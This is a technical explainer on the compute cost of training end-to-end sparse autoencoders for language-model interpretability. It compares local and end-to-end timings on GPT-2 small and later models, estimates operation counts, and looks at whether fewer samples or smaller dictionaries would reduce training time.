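# The training cost of end-to-end sparse autoencoders and how to reduce it

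## Local and end-to-end training of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one hidden layer that researchers attach to a larger network, usually a language model, to read its internal activations. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a turn of phrase. SAEs are a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

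Most SAEs are trained to reproduce the activations of a single layer, which is known as local training. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) proposed end-to-end (e2e) training, which replaces the layer's real activations with the SAE's output and adjusts the SAE to keep the model's final predictions the same. The e2e SAEs needed far fewer features to preserve the model's behaviour, but they took longer to train.

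### Activations and the dictionary

A transformer language model keeps one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), and every layer takes that vector as input and adds to it. This running sum is called the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the model used in most of the 2024 experiments, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve layers. Superposition is the usual explanation for why such vectors are hard to interpret. On this account, the network represents more features than it has neurons, each as a direction in activation space, so the directions have to overlap.

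An SAE tries to pull them apart again. Given an activation vector $a$, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e a + b_e), \qquad \hat a = D^\top z + b_d .$$

The first formula is the encoder. Each row of $W_e$ belongs to one feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero, so $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The second is the decoder, which takes each active feature's direction from the dictionary $D$, scales it by that feature's strength and adds up the scaled directions. Braun and colleagues made the dictionary 60 times as wide as the residual stream, giving 46,080 features for a vector of 768 entries. $W_e$ and $D$ together then have about 71 million parameters, more than half as many as GPT-2 small.

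An SAE has so many directions to choose from that it could reconstruct its input very well by activating thousands of features at once, but nobody would learn anything from the result. Training therefore has to enforce sparsity. The natural measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active on a token. L0 is a count and has no useful gradient, so the 2024 experiments instead penalised the L1 norm of $z$, the sum of the feature strengths.

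The L1 penalty also shrinks all positive activations towards zero, including those that ought to be large, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their alternative, the TopK SAE, keeps the K largest feature activations on each token and zeroes the rest. This fixes L0 directly and removes the penalty from the loss. With a ReLU SAE, the experimenter can only adjust the penalty and measure the resulting L0, so comparisons between ReLU SAEs usually take the form of curves over many runs.

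### Three losses

For a local SAE at layer $l$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{local}} = \lVert a^{(l)} - \hat a^{(l)} \rVert_2^2 + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and the copy, which the literature calls mean squared error (MSE). The second is the sparsity penalty, where $\phi = \lambda / 768$ for GPT-2 small and the experimenter varies $\lambda$.

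The e2e loss keeps the penalty and replaces the reconstruction error:

$$L_{\text{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

Here $y$ is the model's original probability distribution over the next token, and $\hat y$ is the distribution it produces with the SAE's output inserted. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$. It is zero when they give every token the same probability and grows as they become more different.

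This loss doesn't require $\hat a$ to resemble $a$, and in practice it often doesn't. Braun and colleagues found that at layer 6, excluding the first position in each text, the e2e SAE's output had on average 31% of the length of the original vector, compared with 92% for the local SAE. The model can still work with these shorter vectors because its later layers normalise the residual stream before using it.

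That freedom has a cost. The model might arrive at the right predictions by a route it does not normally take, for instance because a feature exploits some transformation in a later layer that the network otherwise leaves unused. The SAE would then describe a computation slightly different from the one under study. There was some sign of this in the experiments: with the e2e SAE inserted, activations at later layers strayed much further from their original values than with the local SAE. The third loss, for what the paper calls e2e+downstream SAEs, holds those layers in place:

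$$L_{\text{e2e+downstream}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1 + \frac{\beta_l}{L-l} \sum_{k=l+1}^{L-1} \lVert \hat a^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The sum runs over the layers after the SAE, and $\beta_l$ sets its weight. It leaves out the SAE's own layer so that the SAE can drop information that the later layers don't use. With this term, errors in the later layers fell to nearly the local SAE's level. $\beta_l$ was 2.5 at layers 2 and 6 but 0.05 at layer 10, and the code halved the KL term. These weights were partly guesses, and Braun and colleagues thought that better settings probably existed.

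### One training step

In the 2024 experiments, one update used 16 training samples of 1,024 tokens each, so a full run of 400,000 samples took 25,000 updates.

In a local step, the language model runs forward only as far as layer $l$ to produce $a^{(l)}$. The SAE encodes and decodes that vector, and the loss compares the reconstruction with the original. The gradient passes back through only the decoder and the encoder. Since the language model never changes, its activations on a given text stay the same and can be computed once, stored and shuffled. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes training with MSE alone on precomputed, shuffled activations as the typical procedure.

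An e2e step first runs the full original model to obtain $y$. The SAE then encodes and decodes $a^{(l)}$, and the resulting copy replaces $a^{(l)}$ in the residual stream. The remaining layers run again on the copy to produce $\hat y$. (*e2e_sae*, the training library released with the paper, has separate methods for the forward pass with and without SAEs.) The loss is computed at the model's output, so its gradient must pass back through the output layer and every layer after $l$ to reach the SAE.

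All of those layers are frozen. The gradient passes through them, but the optimiser updates only the encoder, the dictionary and the biases. This kind of training can't use shuffled activations, because attention in the later layers moves information between positions and so needs the whole text in order.

The e2e+downstream step needs no extra passes. Activations at each later layer are saved when the original model is run and compared with those from the run with the SAE. Gradients then flow back from those layers as well as from the output.

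Freezing the model is optional. In earlier work on codebooks, which are similar to SAE dictionaries, Alex Tamkin and colleagues trained the model's parameters along with the codebook to reach adequate performance. The drawback is that this changes the network being explained.

### What the longer training buys

E2e training addresses a weakness of MSE, which penalizes errors of equal size equally, whatever their direction. For an error $\delta = \hat a - a$, MSE is $\delta^\top \delta$. When the error is small, the KL divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top G\, \delta$, where the matrix $G$ measures how strongly the model's output responds to a change in each direction. KL therefore penalizes an error according to how much it changes the model's predictions.

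Braun and colleagues found such an ignored direction at layer 10 of GPT-2 small. It is the first principal component of the activations, the direction along which they vary most. At every position but the first, they replaced the activation's component in that direction with one from a different text. This changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01, the smallest change among the first 30 principal components. The local SAE still reproduced this component faithfully, while the e2e+downstream SAE mostly discarded it, with a correlation of 0.26 between its input and output along that direction.

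A large local SAE can also omit much of what matters to the model's predictions. When Gao and colleagues inserted a locally trained SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

That comparison uses cross-entropy loss, the average negative log of the probability that a model assigns to the token that comes next. The cross-entropy loss increase is how much this loss rises when the SAE's output replaces the real activations. GPT-2 small has a loss of 3.139 on the evaluation text in the 2024 paper, which corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 4.3% for the correct token. An increase of 0.145 lowers that probability to 3.7%.

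Braun and colleagues picked three SAEs from layer 6 that do roughly this much damage and counted the "alive" features in each, meaning those that activate at least once over 500,000 tokens.

| SAE, layer 6 | Active features per token (L0) | Alive features | Cross-entropy loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| e2e | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| e2e+downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

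The local SAE activates two and a half times as many features as the e2e SAE for the same loss. It activates a little under twice as many as the e2e+downstream SAE, but that SAE also increases the loss less, so the table understates its advantage. The ratios for layers 2 and 10 are between 2.0 and 2.6. Someone reading a model's computation feature by feature would therefore have about half as many features, or fewer, to examine on each token with end-to-end training.

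The SAEs can also be compared at equal L0. At layer 6, for L0 between 50 and 300, the loss increase from both types of e2e SAE was less than 45% of that from the local SAE. This range excludes SAEs so sparse that the loss climbs steeply, and SAEs with so many active features that they are hardly sparse in a 768-dimensional space. The gap was much smaller at layer 10, where individual runs with similar L0 had loss increases of 0.202 for the local SAE, 0.131 for the e2e SAE and 0.144 for the e2e+downstream SAE.

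Braun and colleagues chose their architecture and training design to suit local SAEs and then reused them for the other two types, so a poorly tuned local baseline does not explain these results. Features from e2e+downstream SAEs also scored no lower than those from local SAEs on automated measures of interpretability.

The comparison is somewhat circular, however. An e2e SAE trains on the model's output distribution, and cross-entropy loss measures that same distribution, so one would expect the e2e SAE to do better. The paper argues that interpretability should prefer explanations that account for more of a network's performance, and that optimising for this directly is therefore legitimate. That is reasonable up to a point, but it makes tests on other tasks more interesting.

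The 2024 paper includes one such test, in which no type of SAE was consistently better across layers and sentence patterns. The test measured how much of GPT-2 small's preference for the correct verb form ("the parents are", not "is") remains when an SAE is inserted, with 100% meaning no change. On sentences where a relative clause separates subject and verb, the layer 6 SAEs with similar loss increases scored 79% (local), 105% (e2e) and 96% (e2e+downstream). On sentences where a prepositional phrase separates them, the local SAE scored 96% and the e2e+downstream SAE scored 79%.

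More recent evidence is more favorable to e2e training. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) reimplemented it alongside several other methods on eight models, up to Gemma-2-2B in size. The e2e SAEs averaged an output KL divergence of 0.052, and SAEs trained only on reconstruction did worse. That result is circular in the same way, but they also ran a steering test, boosting features associated with positive or negative sentiment and measuring how far the generated text shifted. When the overall change in the output distribution was matched across methods, the shift on GPT-2 small was 0.155 for the e2e SAE, 0.138 for a TopK SAE and 0.124 for an ordinary local SAE.

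The advantage may not keep growing with scale. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds of SAE on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored how well a written description of a feature predicts when it activates. Local SAEs improved substantially when the number of active features rose from 16 to 50. SAEs trained on KL divergence improved less, and their scores levelled off at around 72 million training tokens. Huang and colleagues suggest that matching the output may be too easy a goal, leaving the SAE little to learn from once it roughly succeeds.

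Braun and colleagues found that spending more compute on local training did not noticeably improve the local SAE's trade-off between L0 and loss on GPT-2 small. They tried increasing the dictionary size from 60 to 100 times the width of the residual stream and, separately, doubling the training samples to 800,000. Getting the better trade-off still required end-to-end training, which took 2 to 3.5 times as long as local training.

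## The first timings, 2024, and where the extra time goes

Braun and colleagues published one training time for each type of SAE at each of three layers of GPT-2 small. Each of the nine runs used a single NVIDIA A100 graphics processor, 400,000 training samples and a dictionary 60 times as wide as the residual stream. The overhead ratio in the table is the end-to-end time divided by the local time at the same layer.

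| Layer | Local | e2e | e2e+downstream | Overhead ratio, e2e | Overhead ratio, e2e+downstream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3h 45m | 12h 24m | 12h 30m | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 4h 45m | 11h 20m | 11h 24m | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5h 19m | 10h 12m | 10h 20m | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The paper's range of 2 to 3.5 times is rounded up slightly at both ends. In a talk in October 2024, Braun and colleagues gave one figure, 2.5 times, for training from scratch. That is the average of the three e2e ratios, but the ratio at layer 2 is 1.7 times the ratio at layer 10.

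The ratio falls with depth because local training takes 94 minutes longer at layer 10 than at layer 2, while e2e training takes 132 minutes less. At layer 6, the local run processed about 24,000 tokens a second and the e2e run about 10,000. These figures compare runs on equal amounts of text, not the time needed to reach a given loss.

Adding the downstream terms to e2e training lengthened the run by about 1%, which was six minutes at layer 2, four at layer 6 and eight at layer 10. The terms need no extra passes, only a comparison at each later layer. At layer 2, comparing the nine later layers takes 6,912 squared differences per token, while the rest of the step takes roughly 500 million multiplications. The increase was largest at layer 10, which has only one later layer to compare, so the differences of a few minutes are probably just variation between runs.

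There are no repeated timings, so it's hard to say how large that variation is. In *Upload SAEs*, a contribution to the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user nixgd released 18 of the finished SAEs with their training settings. The settings for the local runs save to a different disk, under a different person's name, from those for the e2e runs. If the timed runs were set up the same way, the local and e2e runs may not have shared a machine, and small differences between the ratios shouldn't be taken too seriously. The overall pattern is much too large for a difference in machines to explain.

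### Counting the multiplications

Braun and colleagues do not break the times down. The estimate below does so by counting multiplications, but it is rough because running time also depends on things like memory traffic.

Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix takes one multiplication per weight. The cost of running one token through part of a network is therefore roughly the number of weights in that part. Three numbers matter for GPT-2 small:

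- Each of the 12 blocks (one attention layer and one feed-forward layer) has 12 × 768² weights, or 7.1 million.
- The unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, has 38.6 million.
- The SAE has 2 × 46,080 × 768 weights, or 70.8 million. The files that nixgd uploaded are 283 MB each, which is the right size for that many four-byte numbers.

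The SAE has exactly as many weights as ten blocks, and the unembedding has as many as 5.45 blocks, so one forward pass through one block is a convenient unit of compute.

In the backward pass, a layer that computes $y = Wx$ receives $g$, the gradient of the loss at its output. Ordinary training uses $g$ to compute $W^\top g$, which carries the gradient back to earlier layers, and $g x^\top$, which is used to update the weights. Each product takes one multiplication per weight, as the forward pass does, so a backward pass normally takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. The language model's frozen layers have no weights to update, so $g x^\top$ is unnecessary there. Going backward through a frozen block therefore takes about as much compute as going forward through it, which is one unit.

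The SAE is trained, so it needs weight gradients as well as a forward pass, and each takes 10 units. Passing the gradient back through the decoder to the encoder takes 5 more. The gradient can stop there because nothing before the encoder is being trained. Both types of training require these 25 units.

At layer 6 the SAE sits just before block 6, counting from zero, so six blocks come before it and six after. The costs per token are:

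| Part of the training step | Local | e2e |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, up to the SAE | 6 | 6 |
| Original model, after the SAE | – | 11.45 |
| SAE, forward and backward | 25 | 25 |
| Later layers again, on the SAE's output | – | 11.45 |
| Backward pass through the later layers | – | 11.45 |
| Total | 31 | 65.4 |

The figure of 11.45 is the remaining six blocks plus the unembedding. E2e training goes through this part of the model three times, and local training never touches it. For an SAE placed before block $l$, the estimated overhead ratio is

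$$R(l) = \frac{25 + l + 3\,(17.45 - l)}{25 + l},$$

where 17.45 is the cost of one forward pass through the whole model. This gives 2.7 at layer 2, 2.1 at layer 6 and 1.6 at layer 10. The measured ratios were 3.3, 2.4 and 1.9, so the count has the right shape but comes out between 12% and 18% too low.

Under the formula, moving the SAE later in the model reduces the overhead but never removes it, because the gradient must always pass back through the unembedding. At layer 10, the three passes through the unembedding make up 16.4 of the 22.4 extra units. Even an SAE placed after the last block would have a ratio of about 1.4.

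The other is that the SAE accounts for most of local training, 25 of the 31 units at layer 6. A dictionary this large slows both types of training, so the extra work of e2e training is smaller in proportion. The 2024 ratios are therefore specific to a setup in which the SAE has 57% as many weights as the language model.

### What the count leaves out

The biggest omission is the part of attention that has no learned weights. This part compares each token with other tokens in the text, then takes a weighted average of information from them. With 1,024 tokens, and code that computes every pair before masking out the later ones, this adds 2 × 1,024 × 768 multiplications per token in each block, or 22% of a unit. Freezing the model doesn't reduce the backward pass here, because both sides of each comparison are activations and need gradients, so the backward pass adds another 44% of a unit. Most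 of this extra computation is in e2e training, which goes through more blocks.

The count also assumes that the run with the SAE inserted picks up from the SAE's layer. It might instead start again from the tokens and repeat the first $l$ blocks for no benefit. The separate forward methods in *e2e_sae* would make a full restart the natural thing to do. Adding these two corrections to the estimate gives:

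| Layer | Measured ratio | Basic count | With attention | With attention and a full restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

If every unit takes 8.5 minutes over a full run, the last column reproduces all six local and e2e training times to within 4%. For example, it predicts 12h 4m for the e2e run at layer 2, which took 12h 24m, and 5h 16m for the local run at layer 10, which took 5h 19m.

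I wouldn't rely heavily on this fit, because the model has two corrections and only six data points, and other omissions could be cancelling out. The most obvious omission is the loss. For each update, the e2e run has to turn two sets of 823 million token scores into probabilities and compare them. Each set of scores takes up 3.3 GB. This involves few multiplications but a lot of reading and writing to memory, and it takes the same time whichever layer the SAE is trained on.

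Some other differences between the runs are minor. In the settings from nixgd, the e2e runs evaluate the SAE every 20,000 samples and the local runs every 40,000, using 500 texts each time. Over a run of 400,000 samples, that adds about 10,000 texts for e2e and 5,000 for local. The local runs also process 8 texts at a time and the e2e runs 16, although both update the SAE after every 16. This probably matters little, as Braun and colleagues found that even smaller batches kept the A100 fully busy. Both types of training also rescale the dictionary on every forward pass and limit the size of the gradients, so these steps add time to both.

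### Savings available only to local training

Comparing single runs leaves out some of the ways to make local training more efficient. Adam Karvonen lists them in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*: a local trainer can stop the language model's forward pass early, store its activations, share them between SAEs and shuffle them.

**Stopping early** is the only one of these savings that the 2024 timings seem to include. The local runs took different amounts of time at different layers, which wouldn't have happened if they had all gone through the whole model. The saving is substantial in GPT-2 small, where the six blocks before layer 6 account for only about a third of a full forward pass. E2e training can't stop early because its loss depends on the model's final output.

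Storing activations on disk would have saved more time, but the local runs in the 2024 experiments apparently didn't do this, since their times rose with depth. If they had, only the SAE's 25 units would remain, and the basic count would give overhead ratios of 2.9, 2.6 and 2.3 instead of 2.7, 2.1 and 1.6. The change is modest because the SAE already accounts for so much of the computation. Activations from one layer for all 410 million tokens would also fill about 1.3 TB of disk space at four bytes per number.

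An e2e run could store the original activations too, but it would still have to run the later layers on the SAE's output, which changes after every update. Storing the original model's predictions to avoid the other forward pass would be impractical at this scale, because they would take up 82 TB at 50,257 probabilities per token.

**Sharing** activations between runs matters because people rarely train just one SAE. For example, all the runs behind a ReLU SAE's curve can learn from the same activations. Several e2e SAEs trained side by side on the same text could still share the original model's forward pass, since its activations and predictions are the same for every SAE. They could not share the forward pass with the SAE inserted or the backward pass, which differ for each SAE and make up most of the extra work. Karvonen's claim that e2e training eliminates sharing is therefore slightly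 too strong.

**Shuffling** affects the SAE's quality more than its training time. Neighbouring tokens in a text have related activations, so a batch of whole texts has less variety than the same number of tokens drawn from across the dataset. Each batch in Karvonen's comparison of training methods was a single text of 1,024 tokens, while each batch in the 2024 experiments had 16 texts of that length.

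Karvonen suspected that this was hurting e2e SAEs, which did worse than expected on several interpretability tests, and suggested that larger batches might help. The available evidence gives this idea little support. When Karvonen trained SAEs on output and reconstruction error with batches of 2 or 32 texts, the test scores barely differed. However, those SAEs had already gone through ordinary training on shuffled activations, and the experiment covered only a final 25 million tokens, so the effect could be larger for an SAE that never sees shuffled data.

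### The 48-fold estimate

Karvonen combines three of these costs into one striking number. For six SAEs at the middle layer of a model, e2e training could need up to 48 times as much compute to collect activations. Let $F$ be the cost of one forward pass through the whole model. The number is the product of three factors:

- **4** for the passes themselves. There are two forward passes, costing $2F$, and a backward pass, which Karvonen also counts as $2F$.
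- **2** for not stopping early. A local trainer needs only the first half of the model, at a cost of $\tfrac12 F$.
- **6** for not sharing. The local trainer collects activations once for all six SAEs.

Together, that is $6 \times 4F$ against $\tfrac12 F$, or 48.

For a frozen model, the backward pass requires only $F$, so the factor is 3 rather than 4. The backward pass can also stop at the SAE, and the forward pass with the SAE inserted can start there. If the SAE is at the middle layer, each of these two passes takes $\tfrac12 F$, which reduces the factor to 2.

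| Assumption | Model compute for six e2e SAEs | Relative to local training |
|---|---|---|
| Karvonen's count | $24F$ | 48 |
| No gradients for frozen weights | $18F$ | 36 |
| Passes also start and end at the SAE | $12F$ | 24 |
| SAEs also share the original forward pass | $7F$ | 14 |

The table is based on the two halves of the model using equal compute. In GPT-2 small, the second half uses more because of the unembedding, so stopping early saves more than half of the compute. The third row would then be 40 instead of 24, which is fairly close to Karvonen's figure, though for a different reason.

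More importantly, none of these numbers includes training the SAE. For six SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, the basic count is 6 units for collecting activations locally and 242 for collecting them end to end. Training each SAE adds 25 units under either method, which brings the totals to 156 and 392 and reduces the difference from 40-fold to 2.5-fold.

Karvonen notes in a footnote that the 48 applies only to activation collection and that the real saving depends on the relative sizes of the SAE and the language model, but writes less carefully in the main text that the extra passes quadruple total compute compared with conventional training. Neither the 2024 timings nor Karvonen's own runs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B support that claim. In those runs, using local training for all but the last 5% of the tokens cut the total time by about half compared with full e2e training. If $r$ is the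 overhead ratio, then $0.95 + 0.05r = 0.5r$, which gives $r \approx 2.1$. The local runs didn't stop the model early. Doing so would have halved the compute needed to collect activations and raised the ratio.

Karvonen also expects time savings of more than 90% in other common situations, such as larger models or several SAEs sharing activations. That requires an overhead ratio of at least 10. Suppose again that there are six SAEs at the middle layer, and that training one of them costs $S$ on top of running the model. With the frozen-weight factor of 2, the condition is

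$$\frac{6\,(2F + S)}{\tfrac12 F + 6S} > 10,$$

which holds when $S$ is less than about $0.13F$. Since $S$ is 2.5 times the number of weights in the SAE, the SAE must have fewer than about 5% as many weights as the model. With Karvonen's factor of 4, the limit is 14%. The SAEs in the 2024 experiments were far above both.

Savings that large are more plausible in deeper models. If the blocks are built like those in GPT-2, an SAE with dictionary ratio $\rho$ has $\rho/(6L)$ times as many weights as the model's $L$ blocks. With 32 blocks and a dictionary ratio below 10, the SAE would have about 5% as many weights as the blocks, or less. Measurements on larger models in 2026 did find overhead ratios of about four to six, higher than in GPT-2 small.

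## Fewer training samples and smaller dictionaries

Braun and colleagues suggested shortening training by using fewer than 400,000 samples or by starting with a dictionary less than 60 times as wide as the residual stream. They expected "little performance cost" from either. Their evidence is two sweeps at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, one over the number of samples and one over dictionary size. Each sweep keeps the other settings the same as in the three layer 6 SAEs compared earlier.

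Both changes make end-to-end training faster, but neither brings it closer to the speed of local training. Fewer samples speed up both kinds of training equally, and a smaller dictionary speeds up local training more than end-to-end training.

### Training samples

The sweep covers training runs of 50,000 to 800,000 samples. Running time grows in proportion to the number of samples. An 800,000-sample run takes about 23 hours for either type of e2e SAE, close to the 22h 40m obtained by doubling the layer 6 time for 400,000 samples. The other times below are scaled from the measured 400,000-sample runs in the same way.

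| Samples | Tokens | Local | e2e | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 51 million | 0h 36m | 1h 25m | 2.4 |
| 200,000 | 205 million | 2h 22m | 5h 40m | 2.4 |
| 400,000 | 410 million | 4h 45m | 11h 20m | 2.4 |
| 800,000 | 819 million | 9h 30m | 22h 40m | 2.4 |

For local SAEs, 50,000 samples were clearly too few. Braun and colleagues found very little difference between 200,000 and 800,000, whether they compared loss with the number of features active per token or with the number alive over the whole dataset. A local run can therefore use half as many samples with almost no effect on these results.

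The e2e+downstream SAE improved on both comparisons up to 400,000 samples, but not beyond. The standard budget is therefore about right for it, and a shorter run gives worse results.

The plain e2e SAE was still improving at 800,000 training samples. Its trade-off between L0 and loss improved less with each increase in samples, while its trade-off between alive features and loss improved steadily. Training this type of SAE on 400,000 samples therefore already gives up some performance.

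The phrase "little performance cost" describes local SAEs at 200,000 samples well, but the two slower types less well. Those two may still lose little performance, since the returns were diminishing, but Braun and colleagues plot these results without giving figures for the losses.

The overhead ratio compares runs on equal data, so it doesn't reflect that some types of SAE need more samples than others. If each type trains until more samples stop helping, the local SAE needs 200,000 samples and takes 2h 22m. The e2e+downstream SAE needs 400,000 and takes 11h 24m, which is 4.8 times as long. The plain e2e SAE takes nearly ten times as long as the local SAE to train on 800,000 samples, and might benefit from more. However, an e2e SAE could overtake the best local SAE well before it stops improving.

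A higher learning rate might provide some of the benefit of the longer runs. In separate experiments, Braun and colleagues found that rates above their usual 0.0005 produced SAEs with fewer alive features for the same loss, and the effect seemed stronger for both e2e types than for local SAEs. Up to a point, higher rates also improved the trade-off between L0 and loss for very sparse SAEs, but for less sparse ones the trade-off was similar or worse. They kept the lower rate because higher rates could make L0 fall at first and then climb steadily during training, especially in later layers. These experiments changed only the learning rate, so they don't show whether a higher rate can make up for using fewer samples.

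A shorter run also needs a shorter learning-rate schedule. In the 2024 experiments, the rate rises during a warm-up over the first 20,000 samples, then falls along a cosine curve to 10% of its peak. Halfway through a 400,000-sample run, it is still at nearly 60% of the peak, so stopping there would not give the same SAE as a run planned for 200,000 samples. The warm-up may also have hurt the shortest runs because, if it stayed at 20,000 samples, it took up 40% of a 50,000-sample run.

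Later work gives some reason to think that e2e SAEs can manage with less training, although it uses different measures. Kaneko and colleagues trained e2e SAEs on GPT-2 Large with one pass over a billion tokens, then tried an additional full pass. They scored how closely the features at one layer correspond to those at the next:

- The share of a feature's connection strength that goes to its five strongest partners in the next layer rose from 0.327 to 0.335.
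- The proportion of variance in the next layer's feature scores that a linear fit could predict rose from 0.345 to 0.352.

That is a small benefit for twice the training time. Huang and colleagues found that description scores for KL-trained SAEs levelled off much earlier, after the equivalent of about 70,000 samples of the 2024 length.

Neither result contradicts the 2024 sweep, because an SAE could keep lowering its loss or shedding unneeded features long after its descriptions and its links to the next layer had settled. But the right number of samples does depend on what the SAE is for. Common practice doesn't narrow the choice much either, since Karvonen puts typical SAE training budgets at 250 million to 5 billion tokens. The 2024 runs used 410 million tokens, which is near the bottom of that range, and half as many would fall below it.

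### Dictionary size

In the dictionary sweep, all three types of SAE achieved a better trade-off between L0 and loss as the dictionary grew, but the gains shrank and stopped at roughly the standard ratio of 60. Larger dictionaries also ended up with more alive features. A smaller dictionary therefore performs somewhat worse at a given L0 but leaves fewer features to interpret.

Many of the features in these dictionaries were dead by the end of training. A dead feature takes as many multiplications to train as one that is alive, because the encoder has to compute every feature's strength to determine which ones are zero. For the SAEs with similar loss increases at each layer, the table shows the smallest dictionary ratio that would hold each SAE's alive features.

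| Layer | Local | e2e | e2e+downstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41,000 (ratio 53) | 22,000 (29) | 18,000 (23) |
| 6 | 26,000 (34) | 22,000 (29) | 15,000 (20) |
| 10 | 33,000 (43) | 25,000 (33) | 25,000 (33) |

In the sweep, larger dictionaries gave gains up to a ratio of about 60, although a ratio of 20 or 30 seems like it should be enough given how many entries went unused. At layer 6, about half of the e2e dictionary and two thirds of the e2e+downstream dictionary were unused.

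One possible explanation is that the spare features matter early in training. Each feature starts in a random direction, so a bigger dictionary is more likely to include useful ones. Braun and colleagues also chose not to use resampling, which reinitializes dead features, because they didn't know how it would affect the kinds of features found. If dead features are the problem, a method that keeps more features alive would let a smaller dictionary perform as well. Gao and colleagues proposed an extra loss term for this purpose, which is now common in TopK SAEs, but we can't tell from the 2024 sweep how much it would help in end-to-end training.

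Later e2e experiments used smaller dictionaries. Karvonen trained e2e SAEs with about 16,000 features on Pythia-160M and 65,000 on Gemma-2-2B, ratios of about 21 and 28. Kaneko and colleagues used a ratio of 16 on all eight of their models. They chose this ratio after trying 4, 8, 16 and 32 while tuning their own method, which trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's. The chosen configuration had the lowest output KL divergence on 10,000 tokens, and they gave the e2e SAEs the same width. These choices make it plausible that a ratio of 60 is more than necessary, but neither paper reports a comparison of e2e SAEs at several widths.

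The most encouraging result comes from TinyStories-1M, a language model with a million parameters trained on short, simple stories. In what they call a preliminary investigation, Braun and colleagues report that a dictionary with five times as many features as the activation vectors have entries still gave a good trade-off between L0 and loss, with fewer alive features. This model's activation vectors have only 64 entries, so the dictionary had 320 features.

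That is weak evidence for cutting the dictionary that much in an e2e SAE on GPT-2 small. The linked run report has "layerwise" in its title, so these were probably local SAEs. A model of simple stories also has much less to represent than a model of general web text. In GPT-2 small, a ratio of 5 would allow 3,840 features, about a quarter of the number that the layer 6 e2e+downstream SAE kept alive. The smaller SAE would have to drop or merge most of those features.

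For the dictionary, "little performance cost" is a reasonable description of a modest cut from 60, for all three types. How much further the cut can go is unknown even for GPT-2 small, because the sweep covers only layer 6 and the number of alive features varies a good deal between layers. The variation is largest for local SAEs, which used nearly nine tenths of the dictionary at layer 2. Results from two small models can establish that returns diminish, but not the point at which a model with billions of parameters stops benefiting.

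### What a smaller dictionary does to the overhead ratio

Shrinking the dictionary reduces the compute needed for the SAE itself during training, but not the compute needed to run the language model. The basic operation count from the previous section, measured in forward passes through one block, shows how much this matters.

At a dictionary ratio of 60, training the SAE takes 25 units per token. The number of weights in the SAE is proportional to the ratio $\rho$, so in general it takes $25\rho/60 = 5\rho/12$ units. At layer 6, running the model takes 6 units for local training. For e2e training it takes $6 + 3 \times 11.45 = 40.4$. The overhead ratio is then

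$$R(\rho) = \frac{40.4 + \tfrac{5}{12}\rho}{6 + \tfrac{5}{12}\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 5$ the SAE takes 2.1 units, which gives $42.4$ for e2e training and $8.1$ for local training.

| Dictionary ratio | SAE | Local total | e2e total | Overhead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 65.4 | 2.11 |
| 30 | 12.5 | 18.5 | 52.9 | 2.86 |
| 20 | 8.3 | 14.3 | 48.7 | 3.40 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 10.2 | 44.5 | 4.38 |
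| 5 | 2.1 | 8.1 | 42.4 | 5.25 |

Shrinking the dictionary from 60 to 5 cuts the e2e count by 35% and the local count by 74%. The e2e count exceeds the local count by 34.4 units in every row, so the overhead ratio rises only because the local count shrinks. The ratio would approach 6.7 as the dictionary size approached zero.

Both runs would save about 3h 15m, since each drops 22.9 units and a unit took about 8.5 minutes in the fuller count, which includes attention and a full restart. The e2e run would fall from 11h 20m to about 8 hours, and the local run from 4h 45m to about an hour and a half. Because the model accounts for more of the work in the fuller count, the e2e saving is only 29% and the overhead ratio rises to 6.0.

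Reducing the ratio from 60 to 20 removes 26% of the e2e operations in the basic count, and going on to 5 removes only another 10% of the original total. At a ratio of about 20, the dictionary would also be just large enough to hold the features that the e2e+downstream SAE kept alive at layer 6. There is little reason to go much lower and risk losing features that matter, unless a small dictionary is desirable for its own sake.

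The same arithmetic helps explain why overhead ratios were higher in 2026 than in 2024. Kaneko and colleagues timed training on a single A100 with a dictionary ratio of 16. On GPT-2 Large, local training took 2.1 hours and e2e training took 8.4 hours. The corresponding times were 4.8 and 24.8 hours on Pythia-1B, and 8.2 and 50.0 hours on Gemma-2-2B. The table compares the resulting ratios with the basic count for an SAE at the middle layer of each model.

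| Model | Measured, dictionary ratio 16 | Basic count, 16 | Basic count, 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Pythia-1B | 5.2 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 6.1 | 4.3 | 2.8 |

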